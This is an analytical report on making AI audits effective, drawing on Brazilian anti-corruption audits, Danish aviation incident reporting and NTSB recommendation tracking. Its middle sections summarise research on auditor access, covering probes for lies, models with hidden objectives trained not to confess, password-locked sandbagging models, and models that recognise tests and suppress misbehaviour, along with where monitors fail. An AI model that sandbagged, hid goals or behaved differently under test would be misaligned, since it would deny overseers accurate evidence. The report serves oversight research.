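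The feedback designs that produced larger gains are still worth copying because they are inexpensive. An auditor could give the results on sycophancy to the people who approve updates and offer to help write the new test. Comparing a company with top performers is harder because it requires the same test at several companies, and with so few of them, each would probably guess whose score it was seeing. A fixed benchmark avoids that problem, but someone has to set it.

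### Audits that prosecutors can use

Ignoring feedback costs a doctor little. A Brazilian mayor who ignores an audit may end up in court.

In 2003 Brazil created a federal comptroller's office, the CGU, which soon began to audit how municipalities spend federal money. It chooses the municipalities in public draws held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each town, examining the accounts and checking, for example, whether a school the town has paid for exists. The CGU also randomly selects the projects they inspect, and the auditors cannot add others on their own. It then publishes the report online and sends it to the federal body that audits public spending.

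Because the draws continue, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare towns on their first audit with towns that the lottery had picked before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the towns with a previous audit. The paper estimates that 30% of the audited money was going astray, so an 8% reduction would bring that to just under 28%. Where there were local media, an audit in one more neighbouring town also reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors heard about it and revised their view of the risk.

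Avis and colleagues built a model of how mayors decide to find out why corruption fell. In the model, an audit can help voters remove corrupt mayors, make mayors behave in order to win re-election, attract better candidates, and make mayors fear costs outside the election. The last effect, which they call legal discipline, accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption in the model. They support this with records showing that a past audit raised the likelihood of legal action against a town's officials by 20%.

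The 72% is less certain than the 8%, because the lottery ensures a fair comparison between towns, while the split between motives depends on the model's assumptions about what mayors believe and want. The category is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes reputational damage as well as punishment. A public audit without penalties could still cause some of that damage, so the share of the effect that would disappear without prosecutors may well be below 72%.

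Even so, this is the strongest evidence for the view that immunity removes the motive to improve. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, a 10% increase in legal costs reduced corruption by 9.8%. A 10% increase in the perceived chance of an audit reduced it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. A company with a legal shield and a predictable audit schedule would face weaker versions of both deterrents.

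However, the audits made no detectable difference to mismanagement, meaning irregularities that were not corrupt. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the same audits but looked at bureaucrats instead of mayors. The only short-run gain they found was in managerial practices, and it lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. Many of the failures an AI auditor would look for, such as a test that nobody ran or a decision that nobody wrote down, resemble mismanagement more than theft. If the resemblance holds, the threat of prosecution might deter a company from lying to its auditor but do little to reduce sloppiness.

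The main result would carry over to AI audits only if a law made the reported conduct punishable, an official read the report and was willing to act on it, and the people in charge felt personally exposed, as mayors do. The lottery is a poor fit because there are only half a dozen companies, and all of them could be audited. The CGU's random choice of projects would be more useful. An auditor could pick five model updates from the past year at random and ask for the complete paperwork on each, and the company would not know in advance which records had to be in order.

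### Protecting the people who report

The evidence above concerns problems an auditor can find, but much of what goes wrong inside an organisation is known only to the person who did it. Aviation has the longest experience of getting people to report such problems.

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. According to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007), the number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996. Accident investigators also stopped passing extra information to the authority. By 2000 controllers were withholding reports of aircraft coming too close together because they feared punishment. The country's aviation bodies took the problem to parliament, which changed the law unanimously in 2001.

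SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, describes the law in detail. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report incidents within 72 hours. In return, they are immune from prosecution and from discipline by their employer, even for an error that would normally be an offence. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality commits an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. An employer can still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only for safety reasons.

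Reports went up, and a paper on the law, published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years. Dekker and Laursen found more widely that reports increase hugely when a system becomes confidential, and fall dramatically or stop altogether when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them. For example, in 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court assigned them some blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that controllers' incident reports then halved.

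None of these comparisons has a control group. In Denmark, the law that granted immunity also made it an offence not to report, and the regulator issued new lists of what people had to report, so any of these three changes could have raised the count. The two falls in reporting are more convincing evidence that fear matters, because each followed a particular disclosure or prosecution. The Dutch controllers went unpunished, so the prospect of a trial seems to have been enough to discourage reporting.

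A rise in reports also doesn't show whether accidents, or even incidents, have fallen, because the number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose controllers have 100 incidents a year and report 10% of them, and after a new law they report 50%. Reports will rise from 10 to 40 if incidents fall to 80, and to 60 if incidents rise to 120.

Safety can also improve in other respects while incident reporting does not. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, cited an independent study that found improvement in every aspect of safety except incident reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. In a country the size of Denmark, serious accidents are too rare to show whether more reporting makes flying safer.

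A second count of incidents that does not depend on anybody's honesty would help. Radar recordings can provide one for aircraft that come too close to each other, and AI companies have similar records in the logs of what their systems do. An auditor could search a random sample of logs for incidents and check what share of them staff had reported. If that share rose after the company promised to protect staff who report, the promise worked, whatever happened to the total number of reports.

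A voluntary audit could offer only some of the protections that Denmark gives people who report. The company could agree in its contract not to discipline anyone for what they told the auditor, but only a legislature can make a breach of confidence an offence or keep a court from demanding the interview notes. Anonymity would also be harder to keep. Denmark's system takes reports from whole professions, while an audit covers one company, where a colleague who reads about a mistake in a training run may know who made it.

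Confidential reports can coexist with a public recommendation tracker. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, keeps the reports in a locked compartment that only its investigators can open. The investigators then write up serious cases with recommendations for preventing the next one. An AI auditor could likewise publish a recommendation and keep the testimony that led to it private.

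The harder choice is where protection should end. Danish immunity covers incidents but not accidents. Under that rule, an engineer could safely report an agent that had tried to escape its test environment. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably count as an accident, so the people involved would have as much reason as before to say little.

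## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Staff who feel safe can tell an auditor where to look, but the auditor needs access to check what they say. In 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, which Casper and colleagues argued that year was not enough for a rigorous audit.

One argument for giving auditors more than a model's outputs is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of what users might type, so an auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Guessing works badly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour, and for other failures that ordinary test questions don't provoke. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who learns what the tests are can train the model to pass them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

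With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing at them. Internal activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics can look for examples in its outputs, but finding none proves little. If a classifier that reads the model's activations can't tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be pandering on that basis.

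Casper and colleagues surveyed other people's research, much of it on image models and on language models with public weights. That research supports the claim that white-box methods find failures that black-box methods miss, but it doesn't measure how much an auditor loses without them. One of their examples suggests that the loss is sometimes small. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box method on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one.

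*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum but notes that it works on any kind of model, lets the auditor choose new inputs, and produces results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage depends on the model behaving the same way under test as in ordinary use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to growing evidence that capable models can recognise a test and suppress misbehaviour, in which case a clean result is weak evidence. As a remedy, it proposes training a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If the classifier does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently under test, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

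### Levels of access

Researchers have since tried to replace the argument over black and white boxes with a menu. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time:

- Level 1 is black-box access for at least 20 business days, with basic information about the model. It includes versions without safety training and the power to switch off the filters.
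- Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and a description of how the company runs its own tests.
- Level 3 adds activations and gradients, the full internal test reports, and more than 20 business days.

These levels describe what the auditor receives, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much confidence the result deserves. Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, mostly before release. An auditor who uses only the public version of ChatGPT would not reach even level 1, because the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do and its usage limits restrict the number of tests.

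Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. They found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, and they note that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed private arrangements.

They also write that one aspect of access does not appear to substitute for another. For instance, a backdoor stays very hard to find from outputs even if the auditor has the entire training dataset. But they suggest that deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation, because an auditor who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples.

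### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the trade-offs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far one of these resources can replace another in three audit tasks. Cen also co-wrote the earlier *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which left open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

The experiments vary the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranges from the model's final output, to the raw score behind it, to its hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. The auditor gains access to these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries the auditor can make. Compute is the size of the auditor's own analytical tool, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

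That tool is a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever the auditor would be allowed to see and returns a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer and score it on cases left out of training. They repeat this for every combination of access, queries and probe size on a grid. For each combination, they try several training settings and do 64 runs.

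They then draw level curves, which connect combinations of resources that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other. If the score barely changes as a resource grows, the auditor has little reason to bargain for more of it.

An auditor could not run these experiments during an audit, because they require every level of access and known answers. Researchers can use them beforehand to find out what access an auditor should ask for.

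### Fairness: queries matter most

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that give yes-or-no answers, on artificial data with five inputs. One input recorded which of two groups a person belonged to. The probe had to estimate the gap between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups. If a hiring model accepts 50% of men and 35% of women, the gap is 0.15.

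Accuracy was measured by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated gap and the true gap. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from them.

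The benefit of a larger probe is probably an artefact of the set-up. The probe had to learn from examples a calculation that any auditor already knows: average the predictions for each group and subtract. The standard error of that difference can be as high as 0.10 with 50 queries per group, but is at most 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor can do the calculation in a spreadsheet with many queries and doesn't need to see the model's internals.

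An auditor checking whether the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic would also do better to negotiate for a high query limit than for access to activations.

### Manipulated answers: access matters most

In the second task, the company cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and produced an honest and a manipulated response to each query. For the manipulated response, they chose a similar input that received the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

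They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answer as input, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. With all of these inputs, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is still poor, though the average includes probes that had only one query per model and learned almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

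How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a side experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input with the opposite answer without matching the confidence, and the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. The simulated company handed over genuine activations from the substituted input, but a company that also faked the activations would presumably be harder to catch.

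An auditor of a public product can also ask the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those from the audit access, provided both run the same version of the model. This check is simpler, but the experiment did not cover it.

### Lies: one hidden layer goes a long way

The third task used four real language models with public weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The replies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled as honest or lies. In the main test, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

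The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Plus a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

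Most of the gain comes from a single hidden layer. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave better results than 3,000 without it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

How well extra data makes up for limited access differs by model. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities did as well as 180 with access to one hidden layer, at an AUROC of 0.88. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts did about as well as 100 with the layer. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the layer reached 0.88, while 100 with it reached 0.98, so no amount of data tested closed the gap. But the extra transcripts mostly repeated the same few hundred statements, so more varied data might have done better.

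These scores fell sharply when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds of lie. With maximum access and data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a user asked a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject and stated a harmful purpose, and the model chose a different letter from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on these lies. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training data slightly worsened the results on new lies. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

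A real auditor is unlikely to have a labelled set of the lies a company's model tells its customers, so 0.67 is probably a more realistic figure than 0.99.

Goyal and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But their contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probe look better than it would for an auditor who gets one attempt. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, and nobody knows whether the curves would look similar for a closed frontier model. The compute axis also leaves out running the model itself, which can take a lot of compute when an auditor watches an agent work for hours.

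The experiments partly reconcile Charnock and colleagues' view that kinds of access can't replace one another with the hope that they can. A fairness audit needs little more than extra queries, but extra queries didn't help against manipulation when the auditor saw only the final answer. A contract that grants "grey-box access" without stating the question the audit should answer may therefore give the auditor too much access for one audit and too little for another.

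### Auditing games

Finding an unknown flaw in a model is harder than detecting a known one with a probe trained on labelled examples. Researchers simulate the harder task with auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team that could only query the model did not. The result suggests that white-box access helps, but it comes from one model and only one team without access to the internals. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison can't show which of them an auditor should seek.

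*AuditBench* (2026) tested more models and got a different result. Its researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked directly. They then built an investigator agent, an AI system that audits models on its own, and gave it different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internals, sometimes helped.

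That result measures what one agent could do with the available tools, and a skilled human team might get more from the internals. The difficulty of the audit also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and tougher training against confession made auditing harder still. An auditor rarely knows how a flaw got into a model, so a method's success on one kind of planted flaw may be weak evidence that it will work on a real one.

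Extra access was not enough for auditors to identify the sandbagging models, which conceal what they can do, in a game run by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025). For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they divided researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic into two sides. One side prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other had 160 person-hours to identify them from transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

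The investigators misjudged most of the models in both rounds. Black-box methods failed against models that imitated a weaker model well. Probes of the activations were more promising but raised false alarms, partly because the opposing side had planted harmless oddities such as double negatives. Training was the most useful method, and a single correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

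An auditor who wants to learn what a model can do might not need to know why an ability was missing, because recovering it is enough. This is an argument for fine-tuning access, which Charnock and colleagues place at level 2. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbagging models, which they trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to.

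### A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses

All of these experiments use flaws that appear often enough to study. Many of the failures that matter in a deployed product are rare, and the number of queries an auditor would need to see one can be calculated from how often it occurs.

If a failure occurs in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, 100 queries give about a 1% chance of seeing it, 1,000 give about 10%, and 10,000 give 63%. A 95% chance requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 queries.

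An audit that finds no failures also provides limited reassurance. An auditor who runs 30,000 queries and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000 queries. A product that handles 10 million queries a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day at that rate.

The calculation assumes that the test queries are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. The auditor writes them and can leave out things people do with the product, as OpenAI did when it gave little attention to deeply personal advice. Casper and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

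Usage logs help an auditor because they record real use, the company has already paid to generate them, and the model was not being tested when it produced them. But reading them at random is still slow. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, the auditor must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes 500 hours at a minute each.

An automatic filter can shorten the search. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The auditor reads about 10,090 flagged conversations and finds 90 failures, or one in every 112, whereas random reading would find about one in every 10,000. User complaints can serve as another filter. But lie-detection scores fell on unfamiliar lies, which suggests that a filter built from known failures will miss new ones, so the auditor should also read a random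 sample.

Logs show only failures that users have already provoked. Gradient-based search is better suited to finding untried inputs that an attacker might discover. An auditor worried about everyday harm should therefore ask for logs first, while one worried about deliberate attack has a stronger claim to white-box access.

### Records and people

Logs are one part of contextual access. The others matter most when the auditor wants to know why a failure happened.

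A change history shows what the company altered and when, so if complaints about flattery rise in the week of an update, the auditor can compare the versions before and after it instead of searching the whole system. Incident records show whether staff had already seen the problem and what they did about it. Interviews can explain gaps in the paperwork, for instance by showing whether a team skipped a test because of a deadline or because nobody thought of it.

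Casper and colleagues add that an auditor who has the company's internal test results can avoid repeating its work and see what it did not test. Access to the developer's code and settings also saves time, since finding the right configuration for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months. Auditors can find some problems directly in the training data. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

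Companies can share their internal results with auditors to varying degrees. In the minimal form Charnock and colleagues describe, the company answers yes or no to a question about its own results. OpenAI did this for METR when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. The company gives up very little this way, but the auditor has to trust the answer. Full reports and transcripts would let the auditor notice, for example, that a company had published only the scores it obtained with its safeguards switched on.

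The evidence for contextual access consists of examples like these and reasoning about what an auditor could do with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding internal documents and deployment logs to their framework but left them out of their experiments. An experiment on contextual access would be difficult to design, because the value of an interview depends on what the interviewee knows and is willing to say.

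### Why companies refuse, and what they could offer

Companies usually give three reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, users' privacy and security.

Concern about trade secrets has some basis, even at modest levels of access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data or to copy a model's abilities into another model. Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

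Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a fair point about know-how but a weaker one about model weights, because each additional person with access gives a thief one more target.

Security is a stronger objection to access when the auditor gets a version of the model without its safeguards, or a list of the filters' weaknesses, because either would help an attacker if it leaked. Privacy matters most for logs, the material a post-deployment audit most needs. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and removing names does not always hide who they are.

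Several technical arrangements aim to let auditors examine a model without receiving its weights. The simplest is a research interface, which runs the auditor's code on the company's servers. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way, so a limited version is practical. Casper and colleagues say that building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once is an unsolved problem. They warn that some seemingly harmless outputs, such as certain products of weights and activations, could allow someone to reconstruct the model, and they propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

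The lie-detection results suggest a way to give auditors less access. If one layer near the output supplies most of the benefit, the company could run the auditor's probe on that layer and return only a score for each reply. This would reveal far less than sharing the activations. But the auditor would have to trust the company to run the probe on the right model and input, and substituting either would be the kind of cheating that the manipulation task simulates.

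Auditors can also analyze logs and training data without direct access to them. The auditor receives a mock model and a mock dataset, writes an analysis that works on them, and submits it for the company to run on the real ones. The auditor might learn, without reading any conversations, that 0.3% of them contained a certain kind of reply. This method is better for counting known behaviors than for discovering new ones, because the auditor has to know what to count. A small team could complement it by reading a random sample on site.

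On-site work is the least novel option. Auditors come to the company, use its devices in a controlled room and leave without copies. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, records of every file opened, and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. AI companies have begun to use this arrangement too. OpenAI admitted METR's investigators to its offices, and Anthropic has agreed to host evaluators from Accenture. Working on-site gives auditors more flexibility than working through an interface, but it takes up company staff time and limits how many auditors can take part.

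Newer methods are meant to remove the need for auditors and companies to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware where the auditor's test can run on the company's model without either party seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation on a hidden model gave a particular result. These could show an auditor that a score came from the model the company sells. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither is ready for reliable use at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently.

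Most of the support for these safeguards comes from industries such as finance and nuclear power, where inspectors have legal backing. A company that invites an auditor can cite any remaining security risk as a reason to refuse access. Offering a choice of methods makes refusal harder to justify, because a company that won't release its logs can still run an auditor's query on them.

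## What happened to the recommendations of safety investigators and public auditors

An auditor with good access can still write a report that nobody acts on. AI audits are too new to show how often that happens, so the best evidence comes from bodies that have given advice for decades and tracked the responses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has one of the longest public records. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It cannot regulate anyone or start an enforcement action, but it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients by September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

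### How the NTSB's tracker works

Each recommendation has a number, an addressee and a text short enough to check. In A-21-49, an aviation recommendation from 2021, investigators asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to tell its inspectors about a particular accident and to stress the risks that arise when an airline merges or loses many staff. Other recommendations go to states, companies, unions and trade associations.

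By law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing and say whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. A yes must come with a timetable and a no with reasons. Companies and unions have no such legal deadline, though the NTSB asks them to reply too. Its staff compare the reply with the request and draft a classification, and the board's members vote on it. These are the main labels:

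| Closure status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response | The recipient has not replied |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a plan that would satisfy the board but has not finished |
| Open, unacceptable response | The board thinks the reply falls short and is still asking |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient solved the problem in another way |
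| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused or fell short, and the board has stopped expecting more |
| Closed, reconsidered or no longer applicable | The board changed its mind, or events overtook the advice |

The NTSB can keep a recommendation "open, unacceptable" for years, until it decides that more pressure is pointless. In 2019 it asked the FAA to bring all air tours under one set of standards, because some operators were using an exception meant for work such as aerial photography. The FAA kept replying that its approach was sound, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable in 2025.

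The board can still repeat the advice in a closed recommendation after a later accident, or write a new recommendation on the same issue.

Tracking recommendations takes staff. In the year to September 2025, the NTSB's recommendations division analysed 121 replies, held 60 meetings about open recommendations, and followed up 138 times, by email or phone, with recipients who had not answered. The office it belongs to, which also handles the press and Congress, has 29 employees and costs about $10 million a year. A tracker for half a dozen AI companies could be much smaller, but somebody would still have to chase the companies that didn't reply.

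The law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Courts can still admit the investigators' separate factual reports, so a jury may hear the investigators' account of what happened but not the board's opinion of the cause. This protection is narrower than Denmark's immunity for people who report incidents, and it leaves the airline fully liable. An AI auditor could also separate its factual record from its conclusions, but without a statute a court could still admit both.

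### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose a body issues 100 recommendations. Recipients adopt 60 and refuse 15, and 25 are still open. The adoption rate is 60% counting all recommendations, or 80% counting only the 75 that are closed. The final rate will be between 60% and 85%, depending on how many of the open recommendations recipients adopt.

A body that wants to look influential will prefer the 80% figure. It can also raise that figure by leaving refused recommendations open, which is sometimes right because the recipient may still accept them.

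The NTSB's success rate depends heavily on which recommendations are counted. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. For the FAA alone, the figures were 9 and 6, or 60%. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were still open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 12% (9 of 75). That is too harsh, because the 60 built up over many years and the other figures cover only one, but the 90% is a poor guide to what happens when the board asks a regulator for something difficult.

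The board does not give an average time to closure alongside these figures, but it can be roughly estimated from the backlog. When a backlog is fairly stable, the average time an item spends in it is about its size divided by the number of items that leave each year. The NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations in September 2025, which implies an average of about nine years at the 2025 pace of 125 closures. Closures were low that year, and the five-year average of 188 acceptable closures a year implies about six years. A few very old recommendations probably raise these averages, so a typical one may close sooner.

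Waiting six years would be useless for AI, because the company would have replaced the model several times by then. An AI tracker would do better to report the share of each year's recommendations that the company adopted within six months and within a year, counting any still open as not yet adopted.

Acceptance rates also leave out fixes that nobody formally recommended. In 2025 the NTSB counted 356 such changes by companies and agencies, which it calls "safety actions." After a Pennsylvania train ran past its stopping point and hit a bumping post, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach to the end of the line from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Boston's transit authority began fitting cameras to its streetcars after investigators pointed out that they could not tell why a driver had run a signal. An AI auditor may well get some of its best results by talking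 with engineers before the report is written, and should record them.

None of the figures measures whether the advice worked. "Closed, acceptable" means the recipient did what the board asked, and the board may have asked for the wrong thing.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet flying as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter's route passed only 75 feet below the jet's landing path. According to The Air Current, the FAA was supposed to review such routes every year but could not produce evidence that it had.

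The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* records that the agency restricted helicopters over that stretch of the Potomac in January. In February it stopped controllers at the airport from using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes, in which a pilot keeps clear of another aircraft by looking for it. In March, long before finishing its investigation, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The FAA also cut landings per hour. In March 2026 it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace across the country, after an analysis that the FAA's administrator, Bedford (2026), described in *Federal Aviation Administration Response to the National Transportation Safety Board Final Report* as revealing a "structural reliance" on the practice.

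The NTSB finished its report in January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 35 to the FAA and eight to the Army. The NTSB (2026) sent the recommendations for the FAA to Administrator Bedford in a letter dated 17 February, which started the 90-day response period.

The FAA's reply appeared on 18 May, the last day allowed. The agency said it had fully addressed seven recommendations and would deal with more than half by the end of 2027. For many of the others, it said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" them, without giving a date. The next day, AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reports, a senator pointed out that the NTSB had signed off on only two. Part of the gap may be delay, since the NTSB needs time to check, but it also arises because the FAA was assessing its own work.

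Some of the disagreement is about method. The NTSB had recommended changes to helicopter charts to increase the distance between aircraft. Bedford told senators that a nationwide ban on visual separation was more effective than redrawing charts, and that the NTSB could decide whether it agreed. The status "acceptable alternate action" exists for such cases, in which the recipient may have had a better idea. A tracker that recorded only "adopted" or "refused" would have no category for them.

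#### The collision-warning mandate

The most expensive of the prominent recommendations concerned ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. Since 2020 the FAA has required most aircraft in controlled airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which transmits these broadcasts. It does not require ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn the crew. The NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that, in a simulation of the collision, ADS-B In would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds.

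The NTSB had asked for ADS-B In since 2008. It asked again in 2021 for commuter and on-demand flights, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. The FAA agreed that such systems helped safety but preferred to let operators adopt them voluntarily, because a rule could take several years. When the NTSB objected, the FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that it "will not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time". It repeated this in 2024. The refusal was public in the tracker for years, and the FAA did not reverse it.

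After the collision, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In for commercial and military flights in busy airspace. It fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support over the bill's demands on military aircraft, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

The House wrote its own bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB told the sponsors that it could not support the bill, partly because it did not require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out was mandatory, and published a side-by-side comparison of the bill with the board's recommendations. The sponsors rewrote it, and in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) the board accepted that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. Although the board had no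 vote, its published recommendations gave anyone a fixed list for checking the legislators' drafts, a use that acceptance rates do not capture.

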